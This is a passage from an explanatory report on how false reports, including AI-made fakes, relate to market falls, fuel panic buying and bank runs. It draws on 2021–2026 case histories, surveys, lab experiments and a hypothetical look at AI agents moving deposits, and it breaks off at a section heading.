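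Such a fall can be out of proportion to its cause because selling triggers more selling. Suppose every $1 of sales lowers prices enough to make other programs sell another 50 cents' worth. Those sales lead to 25 cents more, then 12.5 cents, and so on, for a total of $2. If each dollar leads to another 90 cents, the total is $10. If it leads to another dollar or more, the selling continues until something else stops it. The amount of further selling rises when buyers withdraw, because each sale then lowers the price more.

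A false headline could start a spiral of selling as easily as a clumsy sale did. The Pentagon story evidently set off little further selling, because dealers kept buying and prices began to rise again within minutes. The same story on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 might have caused a much larger fall. Automatic trading halts, which regulators extended after 2010, are meant to interrupt such spirals, but AI traders that react alike could strengthen them.

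Researchers still disagree about who was to blame for the flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they did on other days, which suggests that the danger lay in their normal way of trading rather than in a malfunction. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the futures market with orders he intended to cancel, including some placed on the day of the crash. How much those orders contributed is disputed, but they were a kind of false signal that no fact-checker would have seen.

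### AI-made fakes since 2023

Searches of English-language reports found no case in 2025 or 2026, including during the Iran war, in which AI-made material demonstrably moved the price of oil, shares or a cryptocurrency. Many fakes have circulated, however. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of the risks of image generators, describes AI-made pictures from 2024 of aircraft landing at a burning Beirut airport and a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. Chinese authorities detained the video's publisher even though the post was labelled as AI-made. The study links the Pentagon picture to a market move, but not the Beirut pictures or the Chongqing video.

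Volatility during the Iran war makes a fake's effect on markets harder to detect, even though the war looks like the ideal setting for a damaging one, since markets were nervous and a single report from the Gulf could matter a great deal. *Stock Market Update*, Briefing.com's running commentary, described "geopolitical volatility" in US shares on 2 April 2026. If yearly volatility is 30%, a typical five-minute move is 0.21%, and under a normal distribution the index falls by 0.3% or more in five minutes about six times a day. A dip like that of May 2023 would not stand out. Real war news also arrives all the time, so a fall that follows a fake may be a response to genuine news.

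The absence of a documented case is therefore better evidence against large effects than against small ones. A fake that moved the S&P 500 by 1% in calm conditions would be hard to miss, and reporters would look for the cause. One that moved a small company's shares or an obscure cryptocurrency by 10% might go unnoticed, because few people trade them and their prices are volatile anyway. Beall, Blask and Reynolds believe coordinated manipulation is already under way. If it is, it is most likely to be happening in thinly traded assets.

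Proving such a case would take the same minute-by-minute comparison of posts and prices, but the posts tend to disappear. OSINTdefender deleted its tweet about the Pentagon, Twitter suspended "Bloomberg Feed", and the Facebook page said to have supplied the picture is gone.

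## Case histories: false reports and panic buying of fuel and goods

Drivers who fill up early can empty petrol stations even when deliveries arrive on time. Suppose each driver refills every 14 days, when the tank is down to a quarter. Some have just filled up and others are about to, so the average tank is five eighths full. Filling every tank at once would take three eighths of a tank per driver. Drivers normally use three quarters of a tank in 14 days, so that amount equals seven days' sales.

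If all drivers top up at once, they take half the fuel they normally use between refills, so drivers who refill weekly would take three and a half days' worth. Tank size and how low drivers usually let the tank run don't change this.

### Britain in September 2021

Britain's rush to buy fuel in September 2021 began after BP truthfully said that it had closed some filling stations because it was short of lorry drivers. Forecourt Trader, a trade magazine, published the government's average sales figures for a sample of about 4,500 stations.

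| Day | Litres sold | Litres delivered | Tanks at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 23 September | 20,131 | 17,560 | 32% full |
| Friday 24 September | 35,937 | 17,740 | 20% |
| Saturday 25 September | 24,097 | 16,651 | 15% |
| Sunday 26 September | 17,705 | 17,460 | 16% |
| Monday 27 September | 20,848 | 20,496 | 16% |

On the Friday, the average station sold about 18,200 litres more than it received, and its stock fell by 12% of capacity, which implies a capacity of about 150,000 litres. On Thursday evening it had held about 48,000 litres, enough for 2.7 days at the pre-pandemic rate of 17,740 litres a day. If every driver had topped up, together they would have wanted seven days' worth.

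Far fewer drivers were enough to cause trouble. In the example, someone who fills up early buys seven days' worth of fuel in one day, six more than the average driver. If one driver in six does this, the day's sales double, and Friday's sales were about double the pre-pandemic average. If 45% of drivers had come that day, the average station would have been empty by the evening.

In the official sample, the average station never fell below 15% full, yet S&P Global (2021) reported that up to two thirds of British sites had run dry at one point. Both figures could be right if the remaining third were about as full as before the pandemic, but that seems unlikely during a rush. A better explanation is that the sample consisted mainly of oil companies, supermarkets and large independents, and smaller stations may have had less fuel.

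Sales then fell below normal, to 14,811 litres a day in the week to 17 October, which is consistent with drivers having bought early and using up what they had. Low stocks had made the shortage worse. In the four weeks to 3 October, stations' tanks were on average 32% full, down from 43% before the pandemic, a difference of nearly a day's sales.

### Pasta, soap and toilet paper

Panic buying of groceries can go further than panic buying of fuel, because a car's tank limits how much its driver can buy, while a household can usually store more food. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) used records from about 17,000 British households that scanned everything they bought. On 14 March 2020, nine days before the first lockdown, spending on staples such as rice and canned food was over 80% higher than on the same day in 2019. Spending on household supplies such as soap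 and toilet paper was up by nearly 75%.

In the 30 product categories with the largest increases, households bought on average 44% more than normal over the four weeks before lockdown, equal to about 12 extra days of ordinary demand. About 70% of the increase came from people buying these products more often, mostly households that bought something once when they would normally not have bought it at all in that period. Newspapers, however, blamed a few greedy shoppers. The pattern resembles the early top-ups at British petrol stations, and it makes limits on purchases per visit less effective than one might expect.

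Those shoppers were responding to a real pandemic. A case closer to a false rumour comes from Japan, where posts in late February 2020 claimed that the pandemic would cause a shortage of toilet paper. *Impact of correcting misinformation on social disruption* (Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues, 2022) compared tweets with toilet-paper sales at 1,200 supermarkets. Among the 10,000 most retweeted posts in its data, only 11 simply spread the rumour, and 582 accounts retweeted them. Another 949 simply denied it, and 356,944 accounts retweeted those. In a government survey, only 6.2% of people believed that there was a shortage.

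Sales and views of the denials both peaked on 28 February. Iizuka and colleagues concluded that the denials had driven the buying by spreading the rumour to people who did not believe it but expected others to. Diamond's depositors likewise act on what they expect others to do.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the statistical model's near-perfect fit suggests. The data cover only 19 days, and people probably posted more denials on the days when shelves were emptying. The researchers recognised that sales could have influenced the tweets, but simply judged the reverse more likely. Their count also leaves out rumours in private messages and in tweets that few people shared. The study does show that a rumour can be widely known while hardly anyone believes it.

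### Australia and the altered graphic

The fuel crisis of 2026 started with a real loss of supply. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. The Star's *Australians feel petrol pinch as panic buying drives shortages* (2026) traces the panic buying in Australia to that closure. Robinvale, a town in Victoria, ran out of fuel on 14 March, according to CommBank's *'Never seen this'* (2026).

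The next day Tasnim, an Iranian news outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guard Corps, published a graphic with the logo of the Australian broadcaster SBS. According to the graphic, Australia had 18 days of petrol left, 16 of diesel and 14 of jet fuel. In *Iranian media publish fake graphic on Australian fuel supply*, Atkinson (2026) traced it to a real SBS graphic from 14 March that gave 36, 32 and 29 days. Someone had roughly halved each number. A watermark for Gemini, Google's AI tool, was visible in the corner, so the forger probably used AI, though ordinary photo-editing software could have made the same changes.

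The government's next count, for 17 March, was 37 days of petrol according to Atkinson and 38 according to SBS News' *Iranian state media's Australian fuel reserves claim debunked*. Even the true figure was easy to misread, because it measured how long the fuel would last if no more ships arrived, and ships were still arriving.

Users shared the fake widely on Facebook and X, but it can't have started a rush that was already under way. Tim Neal, an economist who has studied panic buying, thought that drivers originally filled up because they expected petrol to cost more later, according to Crivellaro's *Chris Bowen warns fuel shortages across Australia as panic-buying hits petrol stations*. Buying before a price rise saves money whether or not anyone else does it, so a rush can begin without fear of empty pumps. Pakistan's fuel companies sold about 19% more in March 2026 than a year earlier,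 and Business Recorder attributed the increase largely to panic buying and hoarding before expected price rises.

It is hard to tell how much extra fuel Australians bought. Demand rose by as much as 400% in some areas, according to The Independent's *Australia PM tries to reassure public* (2026). But Foster's *Australian household spending rises 1.6% in March* (2026) cites an estimate by the national statistics office that the volume of fuel bought in March fell by 1.3% as prices rose by 33%. Both could be true if the surges were local and brief and people drove less because of the price. The estimate is also based on household spending, so it would probably miss farmers filling storage tanks.

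Farmers may have added more to demand than motorists did. ACAPMAg's *It's not panic buying* (2026) reports that McCallum, who runs about a dozen stations in western New South Wales, had seen no great rush of individual customers but a surge in orders from farmers worried about the price and availability of diesel. Some independent distributors also said they could not get enough fuel. At one point shortages affected more than 500 stations, about 8% of the network according to carsales' *Hundreds of Aussie petrol stations are out of fuel*. The energy minister, Chris Bowen, told parliament that there were "real shortages, particularly in regional areas".

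The fake may still have led some people to buy petrol, but no published sales figures separate its effect from that of the price, the war or the sight of a closed station. Its claim about the national reserve was false, though people in a town like Robinvale had good reason to worry about getting petrol.

### India's rumours and its payment rule

Indian officials put more of the blame on rumours. On 26 March the government called reports of shortages a "deliberate misinformation campaign" to trigger panic buying, according to ThePrint's *60 days of oil stocks, 800,000 tonnes of LPG secured, says govt* (2026). False posts claimed that India had only five to ten days of oil left, when the official figure was around 60, according to News On AIR's *Govt Dismisses Viral Claim of 5–10 Day Oil Reserves in India* (2026). Old photographs of "No Stock" signs also reappeared online, Business Today's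 *'No stock' boards, and rumours* (2026) reports.

Fuel dealers agreed that the country had plenty of petrol, but told Rediff's *'No Fuel Shortage, Only Panic'* (2026) that the oil companies had abruptly stopped supplying them on credit and now wanted payment in advance. Dealers in Gujarat had been receiving fuel in the morning and paying in the evening. Saturday 21 March was a public holiday for Eid, and many could not get payments through that weekend, so some pumps were dry on Monday, as DeshGujarat's *Why Some Petrol Pumps Ran Dry on Monday in Gujarat* (2026) explains. Frightened customers then arrived with milk cans, buckets and kitchen jars.

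The rumour of a shortage across India was therefore false, although some petrol stations had run out. A photograph of a closed pump in Gujarat could be genuine and still mislead someone in another state. *Panic Buying At Petrol Pumps In Bhiwandi Amid Rumours Of Fuel Shortage* (Azmi, 2026) describes the same combination of online rumours, temporary stockouts and the new payment rule in Bhiwandi, near Mumbai.

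India's petrol and diesel sales rose by just over 15% nationally and by over 50% in some places, according to the head of Hindustan Petroleum, quoted in Business Today's *No petrol or LPG shortage in India* (2026). Dealers in the southern state of Telangana reported sales of two and a half to three times the normal level. If a station has two days' stock and gets its usual delivery, tripled sales will empty it in one day. The Telangana figures are dealers' estimates made during the rush, so they are probably less reliable than the national one.

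People also had reasons to doubt official reassurance. They were already queuing for petrol and cooking gas by mid-March, according to The Hitavada's *Fuel panic spreads* (2026). On 26 March the government denied that cooking gas was short, but a month later *India to keep gasoline, diesel prices unchanged despite surging crude* (Mohanty, 2026) described its supply as constrained. At the height of the rush, customers ordered about 8.9 million gas cylinders a day, while companies were delivering a little over 5 million. *India hikes petrol, diesel prices as economic woes mount* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that petrol prices rose on 15 May, for the first time in four years. The increase came seven weeks after drivers had filled up in March to avoid one.

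The false material in these accounts consisted of typed claims, old photographs and exaggerations of real events, none of which needed AI. For example, a rumour of an "energy lockdown" spread after the prime minister spoke in parliament about being prepared for the effects of the war, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Centre rejects rumours of lockdown in country; don't believe fake stories* (2026).

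### Deepfakes and dry pumps in Russia

The Russian case of 27 July 2026 involved a much more ambitious forgery. A video in local social-media groups in Udmurtia, a region west of the Urals, seemed to show the region's head, Alexander Brechalov, urging residents to stock up on petrol, citing a Ukrainian attack on an oil depot. Yegorova (2026) reports in *A deepfake of the head of Udmurtia has appeared on social media* that, according to officials, someone had used AI to replace his speech, voice, expressions and gestures in a real video from three days earlier. She adds that similar deepfakes had imitated the heads of four other Russian regions.

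Yegorova's report appeared on the state broadcaster's website. Life.ru's *Udmurtia's authorities deny deepfake of the region's head on petrol stocks* (2026) carried the same denial, and Life.ru says it receives money from a government ministry. Such outlets have little reason to examine whether petrol was scarce, though their state ties don't make the deepfake itself doubtful. Searches found no independent account of the video's effect and no sales figures from before and after it.

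In Sverdlovsk, a region in the Urals, officials went further and blamed false reports for the queues themselves. They said in June that false reports of a shortage had been appearing since August 2025 and had caused much of the extra demand. JustMedia's *Fakes provoked a rush for petrol, Sverdlovsk authorities believe* (2026) reports this claim but also lists facts that undermine it, because they gave motorists reason to queue even without false reports. One chain of filling stations had begun limiting cars to 40 litres three days earlier, and two others had already introduced limits. Lukoil's stations had run out of both common grades of petrol over the weekend.

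The record in Perm, also in the Urals, is longer:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 June | Governor Dmitry Makhonin says filling stations have enough petrol and diesel |
| 26 August | He acknowledges that petrol is missing in parts of the region, and blames air attacks on energy sites and disrupted deliveries |
| 9 September | He calls the situation difficult and promises more supplies |
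| 25 November | The press reports a rush on fuel after an attack on an energy site |
| 27 November | The press reports an official denial of a fake video of Makhonin announcing a "fuel crisis" |

The first two entries come from Nakanune.RU's *Dmitry Makhonin says Perm region has enough petrol and diesel* (2026) and *Makhonin comments on the lack of petrol in parts of Perm region* (2026). The August statement is better evidence than the June one, because a governor gains nothing by reporting a shortage that doesn't exist. The promise of more fuel comes from Burkova's *Makhonin announces plan to increase fuel supplies to Perm region* (2026).

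The order of events in November suggests that the fake video did not start the rush. *Fuel rush in the Kama region* (Ilya Prigozhin, 2026) covered the rush two days before *Kama region denies fake video about "fuel crisis"* (Novgorodsky, 2026) reported the denial. But the video could have circulated for some time before officials responded, and it is unclear whether its maker used AI. People who remembered the assurance in June and the empty pumps in August had little reason to trust the denial.

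### What AI added

Recycled footage can frighten people just as well. A video filmed in March 2026 shows two women amazed by empty shelves at a Darwin supermarket. Floods had closed roads into the city, but Facebook users later shared the video as evidence that Australia had run out of petrol and panic buying had begun. Reinwald (2026), in *Flood-hit supermarket clip used to stoke fear of fuel crisis panic-buying*, traced the video to a TikTok post of 8 March.

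The mix was similar in the wider war. By mid-March, Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) had found at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images, with thousands of interactions between them. These were the fakes that one British organisation happened to examine, and most showed explosions and fires, so the ratio may differ for fuel rumours. Still, the count suggests that AI had not replaced the older method of miscaptioning videos.

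AI lets a forger show events for which no suitable footage exists. A six-second video posted in Bangladesh on 6 March showed a crowd setting fire to a petrol pump because they could not get fuel. It had more than 525,000 views by the time Tabassum exposed it in *Viral video showing crowd setting fire to a petrol pump is AI‑generated*. A Philippine video, which VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2026) judged to be AI-made, gave exact dates on which the country's oil would run out and a nationwide power cut would begin. Precise dates may make people hurry, but a forger could have included them in a written post without using AI.

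The Udmurtia video is the best candidate for a case where AI added something new. Before AI, few forgers could have made a convincing video of a regional leader giving instructions he never gave. An instruction to stock up can also prompt buying by viewers who think there is enough petrol, because they may expect their neighbours to obey it. In Morris and Shin's terms, the leader's words are a public signal. Deepfakes of officials can make people doubt the officials' real videos too, including denials. These are good reasons to worry about such fakes, but there is no evidence that this one led anyone to buy petrol.

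### Why a real shortage hides the effect of a fake

A shortage makes a false claim more believable, even to people who are not gullible, because they judge it against what they have already seen. Suppose a post saying that the local pumps are about to run dry is three times as likely to appear when that is true as when it is false. A driver who had put the chance at 2% should raise it to about 6% after seeing the post. A driver who had passed two closed stations that morning and put the chance at 40% should raise it to 67%.

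Drivers do not need to be nearly certain before they act. Filling up early means spending some time in a queue, and they will use the petrol anyway, while running out could mean missing work. During a shortage, even a weak rumour could therefore lead many drivers to fill up, unless they had already decided to because of the closed stations.

The same conditions make the rumour's effect hard to measure. If a region's fuel sales normally vary by about 3% from day to day, a fake that raises them by 10% will stand out. In a shortage, sales may already be 50% above normal and swing by 20 percentage points a day as stations close and tankers arrive. An extra 10 points would be hard to distinguish from those swings. Sales can even fall after a fake that sets off panic buying, because stations run out of fuel.

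A fair test would need hourly sales, stock levels and the times at which the fake spread in each area. For the Udmurtia video, researchers could compare the region's filling stations with those in nearby regions that had the same supply problems but where the video had not spread. They would also have to allow for any real attacks on oil depots that day. Fuel companies presumably have the sales records, but none has published them.

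Britain has some of the necessary data. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Average road fuel sales, deliveries and stock levels* (2020) provides daily averages for sampled stations, although the department now releases them only quarterly unless there is a substantial disruption. Daily averages would probably show another rush as large as that of September 2021, but not whether a video had lengthened a queue that had already formed earlier that day.

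## Surveys and experiments: how people respond to false reports

Experimenters can show a report to some people, withhold it from a similar group, and compare the two, which isn't possible with fuel sales records. Any difference beyond chance is then the effect of the report, whatever else is in the news. But most such experiments record what people say they would do with their money, which may be very different from what they actually do.

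The best-known survey about AI and bank runs appeared in Britain in February 2025. Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used generative AI to make headlines, websites and social-media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe, and showed samples to 500 UK residents. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6% then said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and 27.2% "somewhat likely". ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) reports that roughly 80% said they were likely to share the material.

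If the 500 people were a random sample, the combined figure of 60.8% has an acceptable margin of error of about four percentage points. A missing comparison group would be a bigger problem. Neither those two accounts nor the Reuters report in Cyprus Mail mentions respondents who answered the question without seeing the fakes. Without such a group, there is no way to tell how many of the 60.8% would have said "likely" anyway, perhaps because a survey about unsafe banks had made them nervous. The reports also don't give the question's exact wording or say how the pollsters found the respondents.

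That group could be large. In *Keep calm and bank on*, Sandri, Grigoli and colleagues (2023) asked Americans how likely they were to withdraw some deposits within a year for fear that their bank might fail. Answers averaged 4.7 on a ten-point scale before respondents were given any information. The spread of answers suggests that roughly two in five people chose a number in the upper half of the scale, yet more than 80% of respondents called their deposits safe or very safe. The survey took place weeks after SVB collapsed, so the British starting point in 2025 was probably lower, but unlikely to have been zero.

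### From £10 of advertising to £1 million

The survey became famous for the claim that £10 spent on social-media adverts could move up to £1 million of deposits. In the part of the calculation that Tech Monitor reports, the researchers projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. At an average balance of £8,267, that comes to £3.3 million, or £10.7 million once sharing is included.

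The researchers had evidently discounted the answers already, since 405 in 1,000 is well below 60.8%. Their number could come from counting two thirds of everyone who said "likely", or from counting 80% of those who said "extremely likely" and half of those who said "somewhat likely". Either rule would be a guess about how people behave.

There is better evidence for the price of the adverts. Fenimore Harper's earlier *Over 100 Deep-Faked Rishi Sunak Ads Found on Meta’s Advertising Platform* (2024) found that advertisers had spent up to £12,929 on deepfakes of the then prime minister and may have reached over 400,000 people. That is about 3p a person, so £10 would reach roughly 310 people. If 40.5% of them each moved £8,267, the total would be just over £1 million. The published estimate may use a different price, but the match suggests that the estimate could reach £1 million without counting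 any sharing.

The steps after the advert appears are much more doubtful. Advertisers can count people as reached even if they scroll past the advert, as many do, whereas researchers ask survey respondents to look at it. Someone who reads a false story may doubt it, or see the bank's denial before doing anything. Someone who believes it may tick "extremely likely" in a survey but still put off moving the money, which takes more effort. The calculation also includes an entire average balance for each person who acts, but a few rich customers pull that average up, and frightened people may move only part of their savings.

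The table applies a discount for each of these doubts. The discounts are invented, and each row keeps those above it.

| Assumption | People who act | Deposits moved per £10 |
|---|---|---|
| All 310 people take in the message and 40.5% move everything | 126 | £1,040,000 |
| Only a quarter of the 310 read it | 31 | £260,000 |
| Half of those readers disbelieve it or see a denial in time | 16 | £130,000 |
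| One in ten of the rest does what they said they would | 1.6 | £13,000 |
| Those who act move half the average balance | 1.6 | £6,500 |

None of these discounts seems outlandish, and together they shrink the result 160-fold. Moving £6,500 with £10 of advertising still sounds alarming, but money moved per pound spent is probably a poor measure of the danger, which depends on the share of a bank's deposits that leaves. Suppose a bank has a million customers with £8,267 each, and every one of them sees the fakes. On the published assumptions, it loses 40.5% of its deposits, just enough to bring down the weaker of the two small banks in the earlier worked example. With the discounts, it loses about 0.25%, which would barely affect it. We can't tell from the survey which figure is closer to the truth.

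The people behind the estimate also had a professional interest in the subject. Sahil Shah, a co-founder of Say No to Disinfo, used to run an advertising-technology start-up and has worked on political campaigns, according to the profile *Co-founder of Say No to Disinfo*, which is a good background for knowing what adverts cost. But the report advised banks to invest in disinformation specialists and real-time monitoring of social media, which is close to its authors' work. That is a reason to want the method in full, though it doesn't make their figures wrong. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the online bank Revolut, told Reuters that such an event was unlikely but possible.

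### What news of a real failure did to people's plans

Sandri and his co-authors had the polling company YouGov survey 6,327 Americans, starting on 28 April 2023. About 1,000 people read a sentence saying that Silicon Valley Bank had failed after a sudden run. Three similar-sized groups read that the government insures individual deposits up to $250,000, that the Federal Reserve considered the banking system sound, or that President Biden had called it safe. A comparison group of about 2,000 read none of these statements. Everyone then answered a question about withdrawing money for the second time.

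The news about SVB raised people's answers by 0.17 points on the ten-point scale, compared with the group that read nothing. That is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers differ. The effect was about twice as large among people who had not known what SVB was, and absent among those who had. This pattern suggests that respondents were not merely giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, because then those who already knew about SVB should have reacted too.

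To translate the scale into dollars, the economists separately asked respondents to imagine that their bank had a given chance of failing within three months. For each extra ten percentage points of risk, respondents said they would withdraw another 4.7% of their deposits. Combining this with the effect of the news on people's fears, the economists estimate that learning about SVB would lead households to take 2–3% of their deposits out of their main bank.

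The British projection looks very high by comparison. At the American rate, a story would have to raise the perceived risk of failure by 86 percentage points for people to withdraw an extra 40.5% of deposits. This calculation goes beyond the range of the American data, in which the imagined risks went no higher than 50%. The SVB news was also true and concerned somebody else's bank, and a convincing story about one's own bank would presumably frighten people more. Still, the gap is so wide that the missing comparison group and the generous treatment of stated intentions probably explain much of it.

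ProMarket's *Panic-driven bank runs and public communication* (2023), a summary by the same economists, compares their estimate with the actual outflow. Only about a third of households had heard of SVB, so a 2.5% withdrawal by those who had implies an outflow of about 0.8% from American banks. The actual outflow for 8–15 March was 0.7%, which the economists call "remarkably close".

The match is probably partly luck, because the survey asked households, while the payment records described earlier show that large depositors moved nearly all the money in the March runs. Respondents also said they would put about a third of what they withdrew into other banks, so that money would stay in the banking system. Excluding it lowers the prediction to a little over 0.5%, which is still the right order of magnitude.

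### Reassurance and who listens to it

Only one in four respondents knew the deposit insurance limit. Telling people about the limit reduced their stated readiness to withdraw money by roughly as much as the news about Silicon Valley Bank had raised it. The Federal Reserve's statement had about the same effect. Biden's remarks reduced readiness to withdraw only among Democrats who hadn't already heard them.

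The reassuring messages mostly calmed people who had not been alarmed. Customers who had been with their bank for less than ten years reacted strongly to the SVB news but ignored all the reassurance. Those with large deposits became more willing to withdraw after reading the statements from the Federal Reserve or Biden. One possible reason is that an official who says banks are safe also reveals that somebody has been worrying about them. Depositors at Toyokawa drew a similar conclusion from the bank's notice in 1973.

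These breakdowns deserve some caution. Only about 9% of respondents, or roughly 90 people in each group that read a message, had more than $100,000 in the bank. With so many subgroups, chance alone would produce a few surprising results.

Learning about deposit insurance does not reassure a depositor whose balance is above the limit. In *Messaging after a Bank Failure*, Pigeon and Yang (2025) designed an experiment to compare explaining the insurance with promising to cover everyone. They planned to ask 2,400 people in the United States and 2,400 in Canada to imagine that a run had just caused a bank to fail. In the scenario, the government then says nothing, explains deposit insurance, offers conditional help for uninsured depositors, or promises to repay all depositors in full. Pigeon and Yang expected the full promise to work best, especially in the United States, which has a long history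 of bank failures.

Evidence from real accounts suggests that surveys may overstate how much deposit insurance calms depositors. Manila Bulletin's *Deposit insurance not enough to prevent bank runs* (2025) describes a study by Philippine central bank officials and an academic co-author. After banks closed, both small and large depositors withdrew significant sums from other banks nearby, despite the country's deposit insurance. They seemed to fear losing access to their cash more than losing the money itself. Survey respondents may hardly think of that fear, because they are not at risk of being unable to pay that week's bills.

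### Watching other people withdraw

Laboratory games avoid one weakness of surveys because players make actual choices, typically with a little money at stake. The experimenter also controls what each player can see. In *On the effects of deposit insurance and observability on bank runs* (Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García, 2012), three depositors queue at an imaginary bank and decide in turn whether to withdraw. The economists varied how much insurance the players had and whether they could see earlier choices. Both affected how often runs occurred, and when players could not see earlier choices, more insurance meant fewer runs.

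A player who sees what others do has a reason to copy them, whether they leave their money in the bank or withdraw it. Real depositors can see withdrawals, which produce queues and screenshots, but not the customers who do nothing. The Japanese students who could hear only the clicks of those withdrawing were in the same position.

A later game by Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia (2018), reported in *Panic bank runs*, removed the two usual explanations for a run. The bank was sound, and the players had no coordination problem that would make withdrawing the sensible choice. Players still withdrew after seeing others do so, even though it did not pay. Depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model run only when it pays, so the result implies that the standard theory may understate how contagious a visible withdrawal is.

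*Bank Run Exposure in a Paycheck-to-Paycheck Economy with Loss-Averse Depositors* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants bid for the chance to withdraw first. Loss-averse people, who mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, bid less than others when they could not observe anyone else, and more than others when they could. Customers who seem cautious on an ordinary day might therefore be among the first to withdraw once a queue has formed.

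These results add to the worry about fake pictures of bank queues, but the players saw real withdrawals and had no reason to doubt them. Someone looking at a photograph on a phone may wonder whether the queue exists, and the more they doubt it, the weaker the effect should be. Researchers could measure how much doubt weakens the effect by running a version of the game in which some of the reported withdrawals are invented.

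Researchers can also use the games to test remedies. Rodriguez-Lara, Kiss and Rosa-Garcia (2022) let players move their funds to a safer "priority account" instead of withdrawing them. This reduced both runs caused by a coordination problem and runs caused by panic at seeing others withdraw.

Laboratory experiments don't settle how often real depositors would run. *Depositors’ Behaviour in Times of Mass Deposit Withdrawals*, a review of field and laboratory research, recommends reading the two kinds of evidence together, because decisions in a computerised laboratory may not carry over to real life. Players in a three-person bank know the exact rules and can lose only a small sum, whereas a customer of a large bank knows little about its finances, could lose the month's rent, and rarely thinks about the bank.

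### Whether AI makes a lie more convincing

An AI-written story could be more dangerous than a human one because it persuades more readers or because there is more of it. Research on a Russian propaganda site gives some support to the second possibility and none to the first. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes an experiment in which 880 American adults read articles the site had published either before or after it began using AI. All the articles were about the invasion of Ukraine, so that a change of subject could not distort the result. Readers of the AI-era articles agreed with them about as much as readers of the earlier ones did, and found the site about as credible. The range of topics on the site nearly doubled after it began using AI.

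The experiment found "no significant difference", but with about 440 readers in each group, it could easily have missed an effect smaller than an eighth of a standard deviation. News of SVB's collapse moved people's stated plans by less than half that much. The experiment also compared AI-assisted articles with ones that propagandists had put together by hand, so it provides little evidence of how AI would compare with a skilled writer. And readers who agreed with an article about a distant war didn't have to act on it, as they would if they believed one about their bank.

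If AI contributes mainly by increasing the volume of rumours, the British researchers' other test, in which they produced 1,000 tweets in under a minute, may matter more than their poll. A thousand versions of one claim could make it look as if many customers were worried, and in Morris and Shin's models depositors act on that impression. But a large number of posts may still attract little attention. Twitter users ignored nearly all the earlier posts about banks when the runs of March 2023 began.

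For images and video, the question is whether people notice a fake. Many Britons say they struggle to tell AI-made content from human work, according to a February 2026 report by the research firm Public First, summarised in *Nearly two thirds (64%) say digital scams and fraud have increased* (Stanton, 2026). Tools for Humanity, which develops technology for proving that an online user is human, commissioned the report. The finding measures people's confidence, which may not match how well they would do in a test, since people can be fooled without finding out.

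A proper test of how well people spot deepfakes has to mix real and synthetic clips, and count both the fakes that viewers miss and the real clips they wrongly suspect. Otherwise, a viewer who calls everything fake would get a perfect score, despite rejecting every genuine denial from a bank. Suppose a viewer spots 70% of fakes but wrongly suspects 30% of real clips, and one clip in twenty is fake. Out of 1,000 clips, the viewer correctly flags 35 fakes and wrongly flags 285 real ones, so almost nine in ten of the suspicions are mistaken. As people grow more suspicious in general, they become less likely to believe officials trying to calm a run, as well as forgers.

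Recognising a fake may not prevent a run. In 2020, few people in Japan believed there was a shortage of toilet paper, but shoppers still rushed to buy it. An experiment could test whether depositors behave the same way. Researchers would show all the participants a false report about their bank and then prove it was false, but tell only half of them that most of the bank's other customers had seen the report and not the correction. If that half were more inclined to withdraw their money, fact-checking alone would be a weak defence, however good people became at spotting fakes.

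### The depositors nobody asked

Even a well-designed household survey would miss the depositors who did most of the damage in 2023. The run on Signature Bank consisted of a small number of multimillion-dollar withdrawals, whereas half of the American respondents had less than $10,000 in the bank. A sample of 500 UK residents would probably not include even one corporate treasurer. Treasurers have far more to lose above the insurance limit and may have a duty to protect their firm's money. They may also have a colleague who can ring the bank and check. It is unclear whether these differences make them easier or harder to fool than the public.

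Banks could test how well stated intentions predict withdrawals. After a real rumour, a bank could ask a random sample of its customers, including businesses, whether they had seen it, whether they believed it and what they planned to do. It could then compare their answers with the transfers they made over the following week. If eight in ten of those who said "extremely likely" had moved their money, the discount in the British estimate would look about right. If only one in ten had, the estimate would need to be cut to roughly an eighth of its size.

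## Simulations and official assessments of AI agents that trade or move deposits

An AI agent managing a company's deposits could move them within seconds of reading a false story about the company's bank. A human treasurer can call the bank first, but an agent might do so only if told to. Most of the evidence on how such agents would behave comes from simulations. The limited real-world evidence concerns agents getting into bank accounts rather than withdrawing deposits during a bank run.

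### How software could act on a rumour

Trading programs have reacted to headlines for years, often by following fixed rules, such as selling when certain words appear together. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described traditional trading algorithms as fast but "relatively rigid". In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Cook (2026) said generative AI can also analyse text and adapt to market conditions.

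That could make markets safer in one respect. A program that only matched keywords could not detect that the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account might be false. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could check whether any other agency had the story. But it takes longer to respond, so a firm that competes on speed has a reason to let the keyword program react first.

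An agent looking after a household's cash would need permission to see balances and make transfers, and a goal such as keeping the money safe at the best available rate. It could then watch the news and move the money at the first warning sign. It would differ from a human customer mainly because moving the money takes it almost no time or effort.

Suppose a customer has $400,000 in one American bank, $150,000 above the insurance limit, and would recover half of that excess if the bank failed. If a rumour raises the chance of failure by one in a thousand, the customer's expected loss rises by $75. Many people would not spend an evening opening a new account to save $75, but an AI agent would have reason to move the money even if the added risk were a hundred times smaller.

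The same agent could also make a run less likely. Before a run starts, it could split the $400,000 between two banks so that insurance covered all of it. If many agents did this, banks would hold fewer uninsured deposits, which caused the trouble in 2023.

### What banks have seen and what Barr fears

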